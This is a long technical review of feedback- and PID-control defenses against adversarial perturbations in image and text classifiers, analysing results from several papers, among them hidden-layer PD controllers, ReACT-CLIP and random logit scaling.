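Designers often cap the correction so that one extreme error can't produce an extreme response. In the two-class example, a cap of c also protects confident answers, because the correction can't change the label of any frame whose raw margin is larger than c. The cap limits the damage an attacker can do by corrupting the reference, too.

The same cap limits what the controller can repair. Correcting the label of the frame at −3 takes a correction of more than 3, but with Kd = 0.4 the correction to the next clean frame must stay below 2 to preserve its label, so no single cap achieves both. A cap works well only if the true class trails by less under attack than the wrong class does on most clean inputs, and a strong attack may make it trail by more.

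Capping the correction causes fewer problems for a PD controller than for one with an integral term. Åström and Murray simulate a car on a hill so steep that the cruise control opens the throttle fully. The integral term keeps growing while the car is below its set speed, so the throttle stays fully open even after the car regains that speed, and the car overshoots. A PD controller stores only the previous error, so it can reduce its correction as soon as the error shrinks.

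Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that strong corrections can make a robot worse at its tasks. They used a PID controller on a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot arm movements. The controller adjusted ten hidden neurons to make the arm move higher or faster, with gains Kp = 4, Ki = 0.5 and Kd = 1. They limited its signal to between 0 and 20 to avoid harming performance, and kept the gains low partly because noisy errors could have an outsized effect on the derivative term. The experiments involved no attacker, and the controller didn't act on output scores.

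Without any intervention, the robot completed 71.37% of its tasks on average. When a constant signal was used to speed up the arm, success fell steeply as the signal got stronger, from about 72% at a strength of 5 to about 58% at 10 and 1.8% at 20. When a constant signal of 20 was used to raise the arm, success fell to 27.37%, and the arm's average height decreased in all four groups of tasks.

The PID controller kept success at 71% for height and 72.5% for speed, but it barely changed the arm's average height or speed on these tasks, so much of that success may have come from doing little. A second set of tasks gives better evidence for feedback. The PID controller increased a measure of how high and how long the arm stayed up from 39.15 to 47.28, and the constant signal of 20 increased it to 47.96. The robot completed 46% of its tasks under the PID controller, 12.5% under the constant signal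 and 40% when Babu and colleagues applied neither.

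## Output corrections that have been proposed or tested

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a PD law acts on a classifier's logits, probabilities or predicted labels. Chen and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Babu and colleagues tested controllers with a derivative term, but these all correct the hidden layers. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe PID controllers that adjust how a network trains, and remark that researchers have so far used only relatively simple control techniques.

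The closest match that includes a derivative term is *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (2026). A language model answers a series of questions under a written prompt, and after each answer the system receives a label that is sometimes wrong. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the error is 1 if the answer and the label differ and 0 if they match. A PID controller uses the history of these errors to determine whether a language model should rewrite the prompt. The controller therefore acts on the prompt rather than on the outputs. It also needs a label after every answer, which an image classifier doesn't get at run time.

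Other researchers have corrected a classifier's outputs, or used them to correct its input, without a derivative term. *ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a proportional controller on the scores.

| Work | What it measures | What it changes | Derivative term |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* | Whether answers match noisy labels | The prompt | Yes |
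| *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops* | The predicted scores | The input image | No |
| *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits* | The logits | The logits | No |
| Perrier | One number derived from the logits, such as a toxicity score | That number, through small edits to the logits | No |
| Malik and colleagues | Image features, for the original and for noisy copies | The image features, and so the class scores | No |
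| Dashtbani and colleagues | Nothing | The scale of the logits | No |

### Feeding the output back to the input

In *Adversarial Training Using Feedback Loops*, Rafid and Sandu (2023) begin with a linear system that strongly amplifies changes in one direction. If it amplifies them 100-fold, a perturbation of 0.01 changes the output by 1. The controller multiplies the output by a gain and subtracts the result from the input. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 100 × gain. A gain of 0.0099 cuts the output error from 1 to 0.01 in one pass, while a gain above 0.02 makes the error grow. This is ordinary proportional control, and it works because the correct output is known to be zero.

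The controller they tested receives only the predicted scores, although their diagram of a control loop shows a reference being subtracted from the output. The controller is a three-layer network whose last layer has 3,072 units, one for each number in the image. During training, it has to learn which input correction tends to go with which scores.

Rafid and Sandu trained the classifier and the controller together rather than adding the loop to a finished classifier. For each batch, they updated both networks on the clean images, ran a 10-step PGD attack with a bound of 8/255 on the combined system, and updated both networks again on the attacked images. In early trials, they trained only on attacked images, and the system did well on attacked images but not on clean ones. They suspect that the controller couldn't tell the two apart without clean examples.

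The experiments used two classifiers, ResNet-18 and the larger WRN-32-10, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, PGD with momentum, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different measure of success. The table gives accuracies averaged over ten runs, with standard adversarial training for comparison.

| Dataset and classifier | Standard: clean | Standard: 100-step PGD | With feedback: clean | With feedback: 100-step PGD |
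|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32% | 48.12% | 84.74% | 59.46% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32% | 48.83% | 93.61% | 72.77% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.06% | 29.99% | 54.99% | 30.13% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 71.98% | 45.60% | 71.87% | 45.28% |

The other attacks show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, for example, feedback raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 51.70% to 72.25% under FGSM and from 49.57% to 59.65% under Carlini-Wagner.

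The large gains on CIFAR-10 are hard to attribute to feedback. On CIFAR-100 the controller receives 100 scores instead of ten, yet the gain almost disappears. Giving the controller hidden features as well as scores added less than half a point under 100-step PGD on CIFAR-10. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained without the feedback loop on the same mixture of clean and attacked batches, so the training schedule may explain part of the improvement.

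The WRN-32-10 result is also surprisingly good for 2023. Both accuracies are within three points of those of the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 collection, although the attacks may differ. Rafid and Sandu report no AutoAttack result and don't say whether their test attacks accounted for the controller. The CIFAR-10 figures are weak evidence of robustness until someone repeats the test with stronger attacks.

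In their tests, sending the image round the loop more than once didn't significantly improve robust accuracy. If a PD controller's derivative term is calculated across passes, it can't be calculated until the second pass, so it would have had little left to improve here. A controller designed for several passes might behave differently.

### Recovering the label from the logits

In *Defending Adversarial Attacks by Correcting logits*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to recover an image's original label from a classifier's logits alone. They used already trained ImageNet classifiers, which choose among 1,000 classes, and attacked the training images with 10 steps of PGD at a perturbation bound of 16/255. The second network has one hidden layer of 10,000 units and was trained on logits from both clean and attacked images, with clean examples making up about 30% of the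 data.

| Classifier | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, corrected | PGD, uncorrected | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.48% | 69.43% | 0.04% | 67.47% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 73.85% | 0.00% | 72.39% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.47% | 72.20% | 0.01% | 88.29% |

After correction, DenseNet-121's accuracy on attacked images is 88.29%, much higher than its accuracy on unattacked images. The attack must therefore have added information about the true label. PGD uses that label to choose its perturbation, which can leave a pattern in the scores that reveals the label. Li and colleagues compare this to "label leaking", a known effect in adversarial training. Some of the recovered accuracy thus comes from detecting the pattern this attack leaves, and a different attack may leave a different one.

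In their own tests, how well a correction network worked depended heavily on the attack. They trained a separate network for each of four attacks on ResNet-50 and tried each network on all four, using 1,000 images that the classifier labels correctly when clean. The network trained on PGD recovered 75.4% of labels under PGD and 85.7% under the momentum version. It recovered 54.5% under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, and only 10.3% under Carlini-Wagner. The network trained on DeepFool recovered 76.1% under DeepFool and 0.0% under PGD.

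Li and colleagues also looked for the scores that most influenced the correction. For PGD, the same few classes, most prominently "manhole cover", mattered for most images, whatever the images showed. Lowering the logits of these classes by 20 almost always made the correction fail. The researchers computed all their attacks on the classifier alone, so no attacker in these tests tried to hide the pattern.

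When Li and colleagues removed the hidden layer, the recovery rate under PGD fell from 75.4% to 41.9%. Without that layer, each corrected score is a weighted sum of the original scores plus a constant. A proportional correction of the logits towards a fixed reference has the same form but far fewer numbers to adjust, so it would probably recover less than 41.9% of the labels, even against the attack its designer had prepared for. This inference doesn't apply if the reference comes from a second look at the image.

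### Proportional corrections

Perrier derives a proportional correction from an untested toy model in which one output measure, y, is a weighted sum of the model's parameters plus random noise. The error is the distance between y and its target. The controller can't observe the parameters directly, so it estimates the error with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements. It then subtracts a multiple of that estimate from y.

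The gain comes from a trade-off between the remaining error and a penalty for editing the output. In the simplest case, with one step and a perfectly measured error e, a correction δ carries a penalty of ρδ². The total to minimize is (e − δ)² + ρδ², which is lowest at δ = e/(1 + ρ), so the controller removes half the error when ρ = 1 and 80% when ρ = 0.25. Perrier's version applies the same principle over many steps. The published formula also has a sign problem, because a positive gain would enlarge the error. The gain has to be negative for the correction to work.

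The model's guarantee of lowest expected cost depends on Gaussian (bell-curve) noise that doesn't respond to the controller. An attacker chooses the perturbation that does the most damage, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to adversarial perturbations.

Malik and colleagues did test a proportional correction, though they don't describe it as control. Their classifier is CLIP, which compares an image with short descriptions of the possible classes. CLIP turns the image and each description into a list of numbers, called features, and the class whose features are most similar to the image's wins. The defense, ReACT-CLIP, adds random noise to ten copies of the image, averages their features and uses this average as the reference:

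corrected features = original features + 2 × (average features − original features)

A class's score depends linearly on the image features, apart from a scaling that affects all classes equally. The correction therefore ranks the classes as if a controller with Kp = 2 had acted directly on the scores. Each corrected score is twice the average score, minus the original score.

With a gain of 2, the correction overshoots its reference, so it can restore the right label even when the reference favours the wrong one. Suppose an attacked image of a cat scores 3.0 for cat and 4.2 for dog, and the reference, an average over noisy copies, is 3.5 for cat and 3.9 for dog. The corrected scores are then 4.0 for cat and 3.6 for dog. Repeating the correction with this gain would make the scores oscillate, but ReACT-CLIP applies it only once.

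The defense also adds weak noise and then stronger noise to the image, and measures how far each moves the features. The relative difference between these two distances tends to grow with the strength of the attack, and it determines how much noise the ten copies get. This difference is the closest thing in the method to a derivative, but it measures change with noise level instead of time, and it adjusts the reference instead of adding a term to the correction. A second measurement is how much the predicted probabilities change when the image is slightly distorted. ReACT-CLIP corrects an image only if the two measurements add up to at least 0.7.

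Malik and colleagues compared it with AOM, an earlier defense that corrects every image with a gain of 1.2 and a fixed noise level. The figures are averages over 12 datasets under 10-step PGD.

| Perturbation bound | Undefended CLIP | AOM | ReACT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 66.52% | 50.60% | 65.38% |
| 1/255 | 3.40% | 55.86% | 58.47% |
| 4/255 | 0.07% | 49.62% | 61.04% |
| 8/255 | 0.03% | 30.83% | 59.92% |
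| 16/255 | 0.02% | 13.33% | 59.83% |

AOM lowers accuracy on clean images by about 16 points, while ReACT-CLIP lowers it by about one. Much of the difference comes from ReACT-CLIP leaving most clean images uncorrected. Among images that CLIP classified correctly, ReACT-CLIP left 95.44% of the clean ones uncorrected, and it detected 93.24% of the attacked ones at a bound of 1/255 and 99.76% at 4/255.

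Accuracy barely falls as the attack gets stronger, because stronger attacks are easier to detect and the correction grows with them. But Malik and colleagues computed the attacks on CLIP without the defense, so the attacker had no reason to keep the two measurements low. Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2019 that an informed attacker could fool a detector based on a similar noise test. ReACT-CLIP is the best available evidence that a proportional correction can restore labels with little loss of accuracy on clean images, but only against attackers who don't know about the defense.

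### Changing the scores but not the label

Random logit scaling, the 2026 defense by Dashtbani and colleagues, protects a classifier without correcting anything. For every query, it draws a random factor m, for example between 0.5 and 10, and multiplies all the logits by it. If p_i and p_j are the original probabilities of two classes and p′_i and p′_j the new ones, then

p′_i / p′_j = (p_i / p_j)^m

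When m is positive, a ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the ranking of the classes doesn't change. The photograph of a cat with logits of 4.0, 3.2 and 0.5 gets the label "cat" for any positive m. If an attack has already changed the logits to 3.0, 4.2 and 0.6, the label remains "dog". Accuracy therefore stays the same on clean images and on any fixed set of attacked images.

The defense makes successful perturbations harder to find. It is meant for attackers who can't see inside the classifier but can send it images and read the scores. Such an attacker typically makes a small random change to the image and keeps it if the gap between the top two probabilities shrinks. Suppose the cat photograph is scored with m = 0.5, which gives a gap of 18 percentage points. The attacker then finds a change that lowers the cat logit from 4.0 to 3.8 and raises the dog logit from 3.2 to 3.4, which halves the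 true margin.

This change does move the image towards "dog", but if the classifier scores the new image with m = 3, the gap appears to have grown to 54 points and the attacker discards the change. Other draws of m make useless changes look helpful.

Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker knows about the defense but not the value of m, and can make up to 10,000 queries per image. With a bound of 0.05 (12.75/255) and factors between 0.5 and 1,000, they report these success rates for attacks on 1,000 images:

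| Attack | CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18), undefended | CIFAR-10, defended | ImageNet (ResNet-50), undefended | ImageNet, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.48% | 73.03% | 99.34% | 56.88% |
| Bandit | 100% | 1.56% | 99.6% | 27.54% |
| Square | 100% | 43.05% | 100% | 48.52% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 17.85% | 100% | 21.41% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.56% | 65.36% | 79.18% | 48.47% |

The Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 was higher, at 53.0%, on all 10,000 test images. An attacker can also send the same image repeatedly and average the scores. With 100 queries per step, Square succeeded against 72% to 74% of images, depending on the range of factors.

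There may be an easier way around the defense. Multiplying all the logits by m also multiplies every difference between them by m, so the ratio of two differences stays the same. For the cat photograph, cat's lead over dog divided by its lead over truck is 0.8/3.5, or about 0.23, for any m. An attacker who receives precise enough scores could try to reduce this ratio instead of the gap in probabilities. This follows from the formula, but Dashtbani and colleagues don't report testing it.

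The distorted scores also make the classifier's stated confidence less reliable. On CIFAR-10, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%. The defense does not protect against attackers who use only the predicted label.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random factor with a calculated change. The defense keeps the top class but alters the other information in the probabilities to steer the attacker's search in a less useful direction. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 99.38% of CIFAR-10 images without a defense, 47.31% with random logit scaling and 30.71% with the new method. The two papers share an author, so this isn't a fully independent test of random scaling.

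A PD controller on the scores could accidentally hinder these attackers. If its derivative term carried over from one query to the next, the same image would get different scores depending on the previous query, and the attacker would have trouble telling which changes helped. The attack's success rate could fall even if the controller never corrected a label. Running the controller on a fixed set of images that already fool the classifier would separate confusing the attacker from correcting labels, because accuracy on that set can rise only if the controller corrects labels.

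## Building a PD controller into the hidden layers

The 2024 design by Chen and colleagues corrects the hidden states, the long lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and uses the layers as its time steps. If x_t is the state that enters layer t and u_t is the correction, the layer F_t receives their sum:

x_(t+1) = F_t(x_t + u_t)

The attacker swaps words or characters in the sentences the language model is classifying. The first layer receives each piece of text as a list of numbers, so a swap perturbs those numbers. The perturbation may be large even when a reader would barely notice the swap.

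### Learning what clean states look like

The design relies on the "manifold hypothesis", the idea that real data occupy only a small part of the space available to them. A layer could in principle receive any list of 2,048 numbers, but clean text produces lists that lie close to a much smaller surface. If attacked text produces states further from that surface, a controller can measure the distance and reduce it. Chen and colleagues prepare the controller in three steps:

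1. They select training examples that the network already classifies correctly, run them through it and record the state at every layer.
2. For each layer, they fit a flat surface, the many-dimensional counterpart of a line or a plane, that accounts for 99% of the variance in the recorded states.
3. They subtract each recorded state from the next layer's state and fit a second surface to these differences.

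The fitting uses Tucker decomposition, which finds the main directions of variation in a three-way array of examples, word positions and features. The table below gives the number of dimensions these surfaces need in the first six layers of OPT-1.3B, a language model whose states have 2,048 features.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface for states | 191 | 148 | 224 | 337 | 451 | 549 |
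| Surface for differences | 191 | 355 | 1,001 | 1,352 | 1,494 | 1,535 |

The controller can only detect a deviation that points away from a surface. By the sixth layer, the surface for differences takes up three quarters of the space and the surface for states takes up about a quarter, so the controller can detect much less with the surface for differences.

### The loss at each layer

At run time, the controller looks for corrections that keep a "running loss" small across the layers. In the full PID version, the loss at layer t is

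½‖f_P(x_t + u_t)‖² + ½‖f_I(x_t + u_t + x_0 + … + x_(t−1))‖² + ½‖f_D(x_t + u_t − x_(t−1))‖² + (c/2)‖u_t‖²

The double bars stand for length, and each f measures how far the quantity in brackets lies from its surface.

- The proportional term compares the corrected state with the surface for clean states.
- The integral term adds up the states so far and compares the total with a surface fitted to clean totals.
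- The derivative term compares the change since the previous layer with the surface for clean differences.
- The last term is a penalty on large corrections, and c sets how heavy it is.

Chen and colleagues tried only 0 and 0.5 for each gain and settled on Kp = Kd = 0.5 and Ki = 0, which removes the integral term and turns the PID controller into a PD controller. The value 0.5 matches the factors of ½ in the loss, so the search apparently amounted to switching each term on or off. They suggest that controllers with an integral term did worse because the term adds up noise from every layer, including errors in the fitted surfaces.

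This derivative term compares the change in the state with its own reference, learned from clean data, whereas the standard PD rule uses the change in a single error, e_k − e_(k−1). The gains here weight terms in a loss instead of multiplying errors directly.

None of these terms needs the true label, because they compare the states only with surfaces fitted in advance. Training labels matter only during preparation, when they show which examples the network classifies correctly.

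A drawback of working without the label is that the loss is just as low for a state typical of the wrong class as for one typical of the right class, because all the classes share the same surfaces. The proportional term uses the point on the surface nearest to the perturbed state as its reference.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each state is two numbers and one layer rotates every state by a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Clean states lie on the horizontal axis before this layer and on the vertical axis after it. For example, the state of a clean cat image goes from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The rest of the network adds ten times the first number to the second and outputs "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The controller acts only on the state after the rotation.

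An attack shifts that state from (0, 4) to (−1, 4). The total falls from 4 to −6, and the answer becomes "dog". The proportional term measures a distance of 1 from the vertical axis. Without a penalty, the best correction is (1, 0), which restores the clean state. With c = 0.25, the best correction is proportional control with a gain of 0.8, which removes 80% of the deviation, as in Perrier's one-step case. The state becomes (−0.2, 4), the total is 2, and the answer is "cat" again.

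*Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) explains the benefit in terms of distance to the decision boundary. Without the controller, a shift of length 0.4 in the worst direction is enough to change the clean cat's label. If the controller projects every state onto the axis, it removes any movement off the axis, and the attacker needs a shift of length 4.

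They also prove that, for a flat boundary with a random orientation, the distance to the boundary without projection is on average at most √(r/d) times the distance with it, where the surface has r dimensions and the whole space has d. For r = 191 and d = 2,048, this factor is about 0.31. Training doesn't produce randomly oriented boundaries, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the gain for a real network.

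The derivative term also uses the state before the rotation. The rotation changes a clean state from (a, 0) to (0, a), a difference of (−a, a), so the two numbers in a clean difference always add up to zero. The derivative term pushes the measured difference back towards that pattern. The table compares three attacks on the same cat, with no penalty on the correction. The clean state after the rotation would be (0, 4) in every row.

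| State before the rotation | State after it | Corrected by P alone | Corrected by P and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1), "dog" | (0, 4), "cat" |
| (4, 1) | (−1, 4) | (0, 4), "cat" | (0, 5), "cat" |
| (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1), "dog" | (0, −1), "dog" |

In the first row, the perturbation is negligible before the layer and large after it. Much of the damage lies along the vertical axis, where the proportional term doesn't respond to it. The derivative term does, because the components of the difference, (−5, −1), add up to −6 instead of zero. Even with a penalty of c = 0.25, the two terms together bring the state to about (0.4, 2.1), which is still classified as "cat".

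In the second row, the earlier state is already off its line. The proportional term alone recovers the clean state, but adding the derivative term makes the result worse because the loss uses the uncorrected earlier state. A larger error of the opposite sign in the earlier state could push the result past zero and change the label to "dog".

The attack in the third row moves the input along the line of clean states. Both terms are zero because a clean dog image could have produced exactly these two states. A controller on the output scores has the same limit, but here the attacker also has to match the hidden states of a clean dog image.

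If the layer only rotated states, it would have turned (4, 0) into (0, 4), so the first row couldn't occur. The derivative term adds information here only because the layer amplified a tiny deviation.

### The proportional-only ancestors

The method began as proportional control for image classifiers. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* compresses each hidden state, rebuilds it and uses the difference between the rebuilt state and the original as the error. The loss is the squared length of this error plus a penalty on the correction. The compression can be linear, which gives a flat surface like the one in the 2024 design, or use an autoencoder, which allows a curved surface.

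The 2021 controller has no ready-made formula for its corrections. It solves a new optimisation problem for every input:

1. It sets all the corrections to zero, runs the input through the network and adds up the losses at all layers.
2. It works backwards from the last layer to calculate how each state affects the losses that follow.
3. It adjusts every correction in the direction that lowers the total, then repeats the process.

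Training a network uses the same forward and backward calculations, but it adjusts the weights for all inputs, while the controller adjusts the corrections for a single input. The backward step lets the controller accept a slightly worse state at one layer if this prevents larger errors later. In a demonstration with 1,500 two-dimensional points, 1,000 rounds of adjustment raised accuracy under FGSM attacks from 86% to 100%.

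The 2022 version is faster because it needs only three full rounds. It starts by moving each state to its rebuilt version, then adjusts each layer's correction ten times during every backward pass. It also trains the autoencoders partly on classification, so that the network is more likely to label the rebuilt states correctly. This training uses labels, but the controller still needs none at run time.

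In the same paper, Chen and colleagues note that the corrections can cause wrong answers if the surfaces don't fit clean data well. An autoencoder may also alter a state that is already on the surface, whereas a true projection would not. They observed that penalising large corrections helps when the surfaces are inaccurate, but they had no theoretical explanation for this.

### Replacing the optimisation with a formula

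In *Self-Healing Robust and Fair Neural Networks via Optimal Control*, a dissertation that includes the PID design, Chen (2024) derives a formula because solving an optimisation problem for every input is too slow for large language models. The derivation assumes that every layer acts as an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect a state but not stretch it. It also assumes that the surfaces are flat, that each layer maps one clean surface exactly onto the next, and that the surfaces for states are perpendicular to those for differences.

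The resulting correction removes a fixed share of the part of x_t that lies off the surface. The share that remains at layer t is

α_t = c / (1 + λ_(t+1) + c)

The number λ accounts for the cost that leftover errors cause at later layers. It is zero after the last layer, and the designer works backwards from there:

λ_t = c (1 + λ_(t+1)) / (1 + λ_(t+1) + c)

With three layers and c = 0.25, the controller removes 80% of the deviation at the last layer and about 83% at each of the two before it. The earlier corrections are slightly stronger because any error they leave also adds to the loss at every later layer.

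The designer can calculate all these shares in advance, so each correction takes little more than a multiplication. Chen and colleagues measured the time needed to process 10,000 test examples:

| Model | No controller | Formula | Optimisation for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6.4 s | 6.4 s | 62.3 s |
| RoBERTa-large | 36.0 s | 36.5 s | 263.8 s |
| OPT-1.3B | 123.5 s | 124.1 s | 757.1 s |

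The correction in this formula depends only on the current state, which is a serious drawback for PD control. To derive the formula, Chen and colleagues replace the loss with an upper bound in which the previous state contributes only a constant and so doesn't affect the best correction. (As printed, the bound needs an extra factor of two to hold in general.) The formula still includes the surface for differences, but the controller compares it with the state itself instead of the change between layers.

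In the two-dimensional example, this would damage a clean input. The clean cat's state, (0, 4), lies on the line for states but not on the line for differences. With no penalty, the only state that satisfies both terms is (0, 0), where the lines cross. The network can't distinguish a cat from a dog at that point. Surfaces with hundreds of dimensions can intersect in much more than a single point, so the effect on a real network may be far milder.

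Assuming that the surfaces are perpendicular doesn't solve this problem. Any direction within the surface for states is then entirely off the surface for differences, so the derivative term penalises it in full. Every direction is penalised by at least one term, so the combined controller shrinks clean states too. Under this assumption, adding the two measurements doesn't give a single projection, although Chen and colleagues state that it does.

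It would do so if the directions off one surface were perpendicular to the directions off the other. That is impossible in the first five layers of OPT-1.3B. In the first layer, each surface leaves out 1,857 of the 2,048 dimensions, and two perpendicular sets of that size would need 3,714 dimensions.

With the proportional term alone, the derivation involves only one surface, and the formula follows from the remaining assumptions. The derivation therefore supports a fast proportional controller better than it supports a PD one. In the tests, adding the derivative term usually raised accuracy under attack, but if the controller followed the formula, the improvement can't have come from comparing successive layers. It may have come from stronger corrections or from correcting in more directions.

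When the surfaces captured 99% of the variance, the formula gave slightly higher accuracy than the slower optimisation under all four attacks on each of three models, and slightly lower accuracy on clean text. Minimising the loss more carefully therefore didn't produce more correct labels under attack, which can happen because the loss contains no label.

With surfaces that captured only 85%, the formula worked poorly. RoBERTa-large classified 44.54% of clean examples correctly with the formula and 86.52% with the optimisation. DistilBERT's accuracy with the formula was 34.28% on clean text and under every attack, about what a classifier would get by always choosing the same one of the three possible answers. This would be expected if the corrections had erased the differences between inputs.

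### What the error analysis proves

The error analysis compares the corrected state of an attacked input with the state that the clean input would have produced without a controller. It splits the initial perturbation into a part along the surface, z∥, and a part perpendicular to it, z⊥. Under the same assumptions as the formula, the squared distance between the two states after t layers is

(α_0 × α_1 × … × α_(t−1))² ‖z⊥‖² + ‖z∥‖²

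In the proof, the controller leaves the clean state alone because it lies on the surface. At each layer, the controller reduces the perpendicular part of the perturbation to a share α of its length. Rotations and reflections don't change the length of the perpendicular part or the part along the surface. In the three-layer example with c = 0.25, a perpendicular part of length 1 shrinks to about 0.006. A part of length 0.5 along the surface doesn't shrink, so almost all the remaining error comes from that part.

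This result is exact, but it concerns the distance between states, not the label, so a small remaining error can still change the label if the clean state is close to a decision boundary. The controller does not counter an attack that moves the input only along the surface. The problem with the derivative term also applies here, because the proof requires the controller to leave clean states unchanged.

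Assuming that layers never stretch a state also removes much of the problem the controller is supposed to solve. In such a network, a small perturbation stays the same size through all the layers even without a controller, whereas real networks are vulnerable partly because their layers amplify some perturbations.

The result also gives little reason to control the hidden layers. With no penalty on corrections, every α is zero, so projecting the input once removes the whole perpendicular part and leaves later layers nothing to correct. But *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control* found that correcting all the layers worked better than correcting the input alone under nearly every attack tested. That advantage must come from features of real networks that the simplified analysis omits, such as layers that amplify errors or surfaces that fit imperfectly.

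Chen argues that the formula still has a role in nonlinear networks. Near a given state, a layer acts approximately as a matrix, and any square matrix is the product of an orthogonal matrix and a triangular one. The formula is meant to control the orthogonal part. But only the triangular part can change a perturbation's size, so this argument doesn't address how layers amplify perturbations.

The earlier papers prove results for proportional control under less restrictive assumptions. The 2021 paper bounds the error for linear layers that stretch states. The bound grows with the largest amplification the layers can produce together, so for ten layers that each double every length, it would allow the error to grow 1,024-fold. This factor also applies to the part of the perturbation along the surface, which the controller doesn't reduce.

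The 2022 paper extends the analysis to nonlinear layers and curved surfaces, but only for perturbations below a certain size, which shrinks as the layers stretch and bend the states more. The proof also requires smooth layers, which excludes the common ReLU function because it has a sharp corner at zero. Neither result covers a derivative term. A word swap may also be too large a perturbation for the 2022 result to apply.

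Chen and colleagues compared the error predicted by the 2024 formula with the measured error. Under A2T, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, the average gap was 3.2 for a model with 6 layers, 4.3 for one with 12 and 5.2 for one with 24. They attribute the increase to the formula's assumptions failing more badly with depth. But these are three different models, so depth may not be the only cause, and without the size of the errors themselves it's hard to tell whether the gaps are large. The figures for a second attack, TextBugger, are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying mistake.

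They also measured how far attacked inputs lay from the fitted surfaces in the first six layers of OPT-1.3B. The distances were 1.8, 9.6, 7.0, 6.3, 7.5 and 16.7, so every layer had a deviation to correct, although it didn't grow steadily. The table gives no distances for clean inputs, so it doesn't show how much of the deviation the attack caused.

### How this differs from correcting the scores

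The hidden-layer controller can reduce a deviation at an early layer, before later layers amplify it, whereas a controller on the scores acts only after the deviation has passed through the whole network.

The fitted surfaces also show how much easier it is to detect a perturbation in a hidden layer than in the scores. In the first layer of OPT-1.3B, clean states occupy 191 of the 2,048 dimensions, so a perturbation can be detected in any of the other 1,857. A classifier with three possible answers has only three scores, and the scores of clean inputs probably vary in all three dimensions. If so, an attack would not stand out in any direction, and the same design applied to the scores would make no correction.

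Success in the hidden layers is therefore weak evidence that a PD controller would work on the outputs. The hidden-layer method depends on many unused dimensions, and its fast version doesn't use the change from one layer to the next. A controller on the scores would probably need to get its reference from elsewhere, such as a second model or a cleaned copy of the input.

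## Measuring the gain under attack and the cost on clean inputs

A controller is worth adding if it improves accuracy on attacked inputs enough to make up for any loss on clean ones. The most detailed figures for a PD controller come from Chen and colleagues' hidden-layer experiments on text classifiers.

### The 2024 tests on language models

The classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs came from two standard collections, SNLI and the harder MNLI. Four attack programs changed the sentences:

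- A2T replaces important words with synonyms.
- PSO searches for a damaging combination of word changes by improving a whole population of candidates.
- TextBugger finds the words that matter most to the model and picks the most effective change.
- TextFooler replaces important words with close equivalents until the model's answer changes.

The table gives accuracy on SNLI for five models without adversarial training. Each cell shows the accuracy without the controller, then with it.

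| Attack | DistilBERT | RoBERTa-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 87.24% → 86.05% | 90.87% → 90.64% | 90.36% → 89.75% | 92.39% → 92.05% | 91.24% → 88.69% |
| A2T | 53.89% → 62.31% | 58.36% → 64.11% | 74.18% → 75.54% | 59.40% → 64.95% | 49.15% → 63.28% |
| PSO | 49.84% → 54.96% | 51.44% → 54.40% | 66.84% → 67.55% | 52.15% → 56.70% | 48.00% → 60.06% |
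| TextBugger | 24.73% → 40.26% | 35.90% → 43.20% | 64.13% → 64.41% | 33.72% → 42.43% | 17.57% → 41.79% |
| TextFooler | 24.69% → 41.73% | 27.03% → 37.35% | 56.37% → 58.27% | 26.43% → 37.29% | 16.64% → 44.70% |

Chen and colleagues report that DistilBERT improved by 15% under TextBugger and 16% under TextFooler, and lost 1% on clean text. These are percentage points, since a relative increase of 15% would have raised accuracy under TextBugger from 24.73% to only 28.4%. The differences in their table are slightly larger, at 15.5 and 17.0 points, with a clean loss of 1.2 points.

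DistilBERT gets most answers wrong under these two attacks, even with the controller. Without it, the model's accuracy of 25% is lower than it would get by always giving the same answer. That baseline is so low that even the controller with poorly fitted surfaces, which scored 34.28% on both clean and attacked text, counts as an improvement of almost 10 points under TextFooler.

The controller also helped models that had already been adversarially trained. DistilBERT trained on A2T examples improved by 12.0 points under TextBugger and 12.2 under TextFooler, but lost 0.9 points on clean inputs. Under A2T, the attack used in its training, it improved by only 0.03 points.

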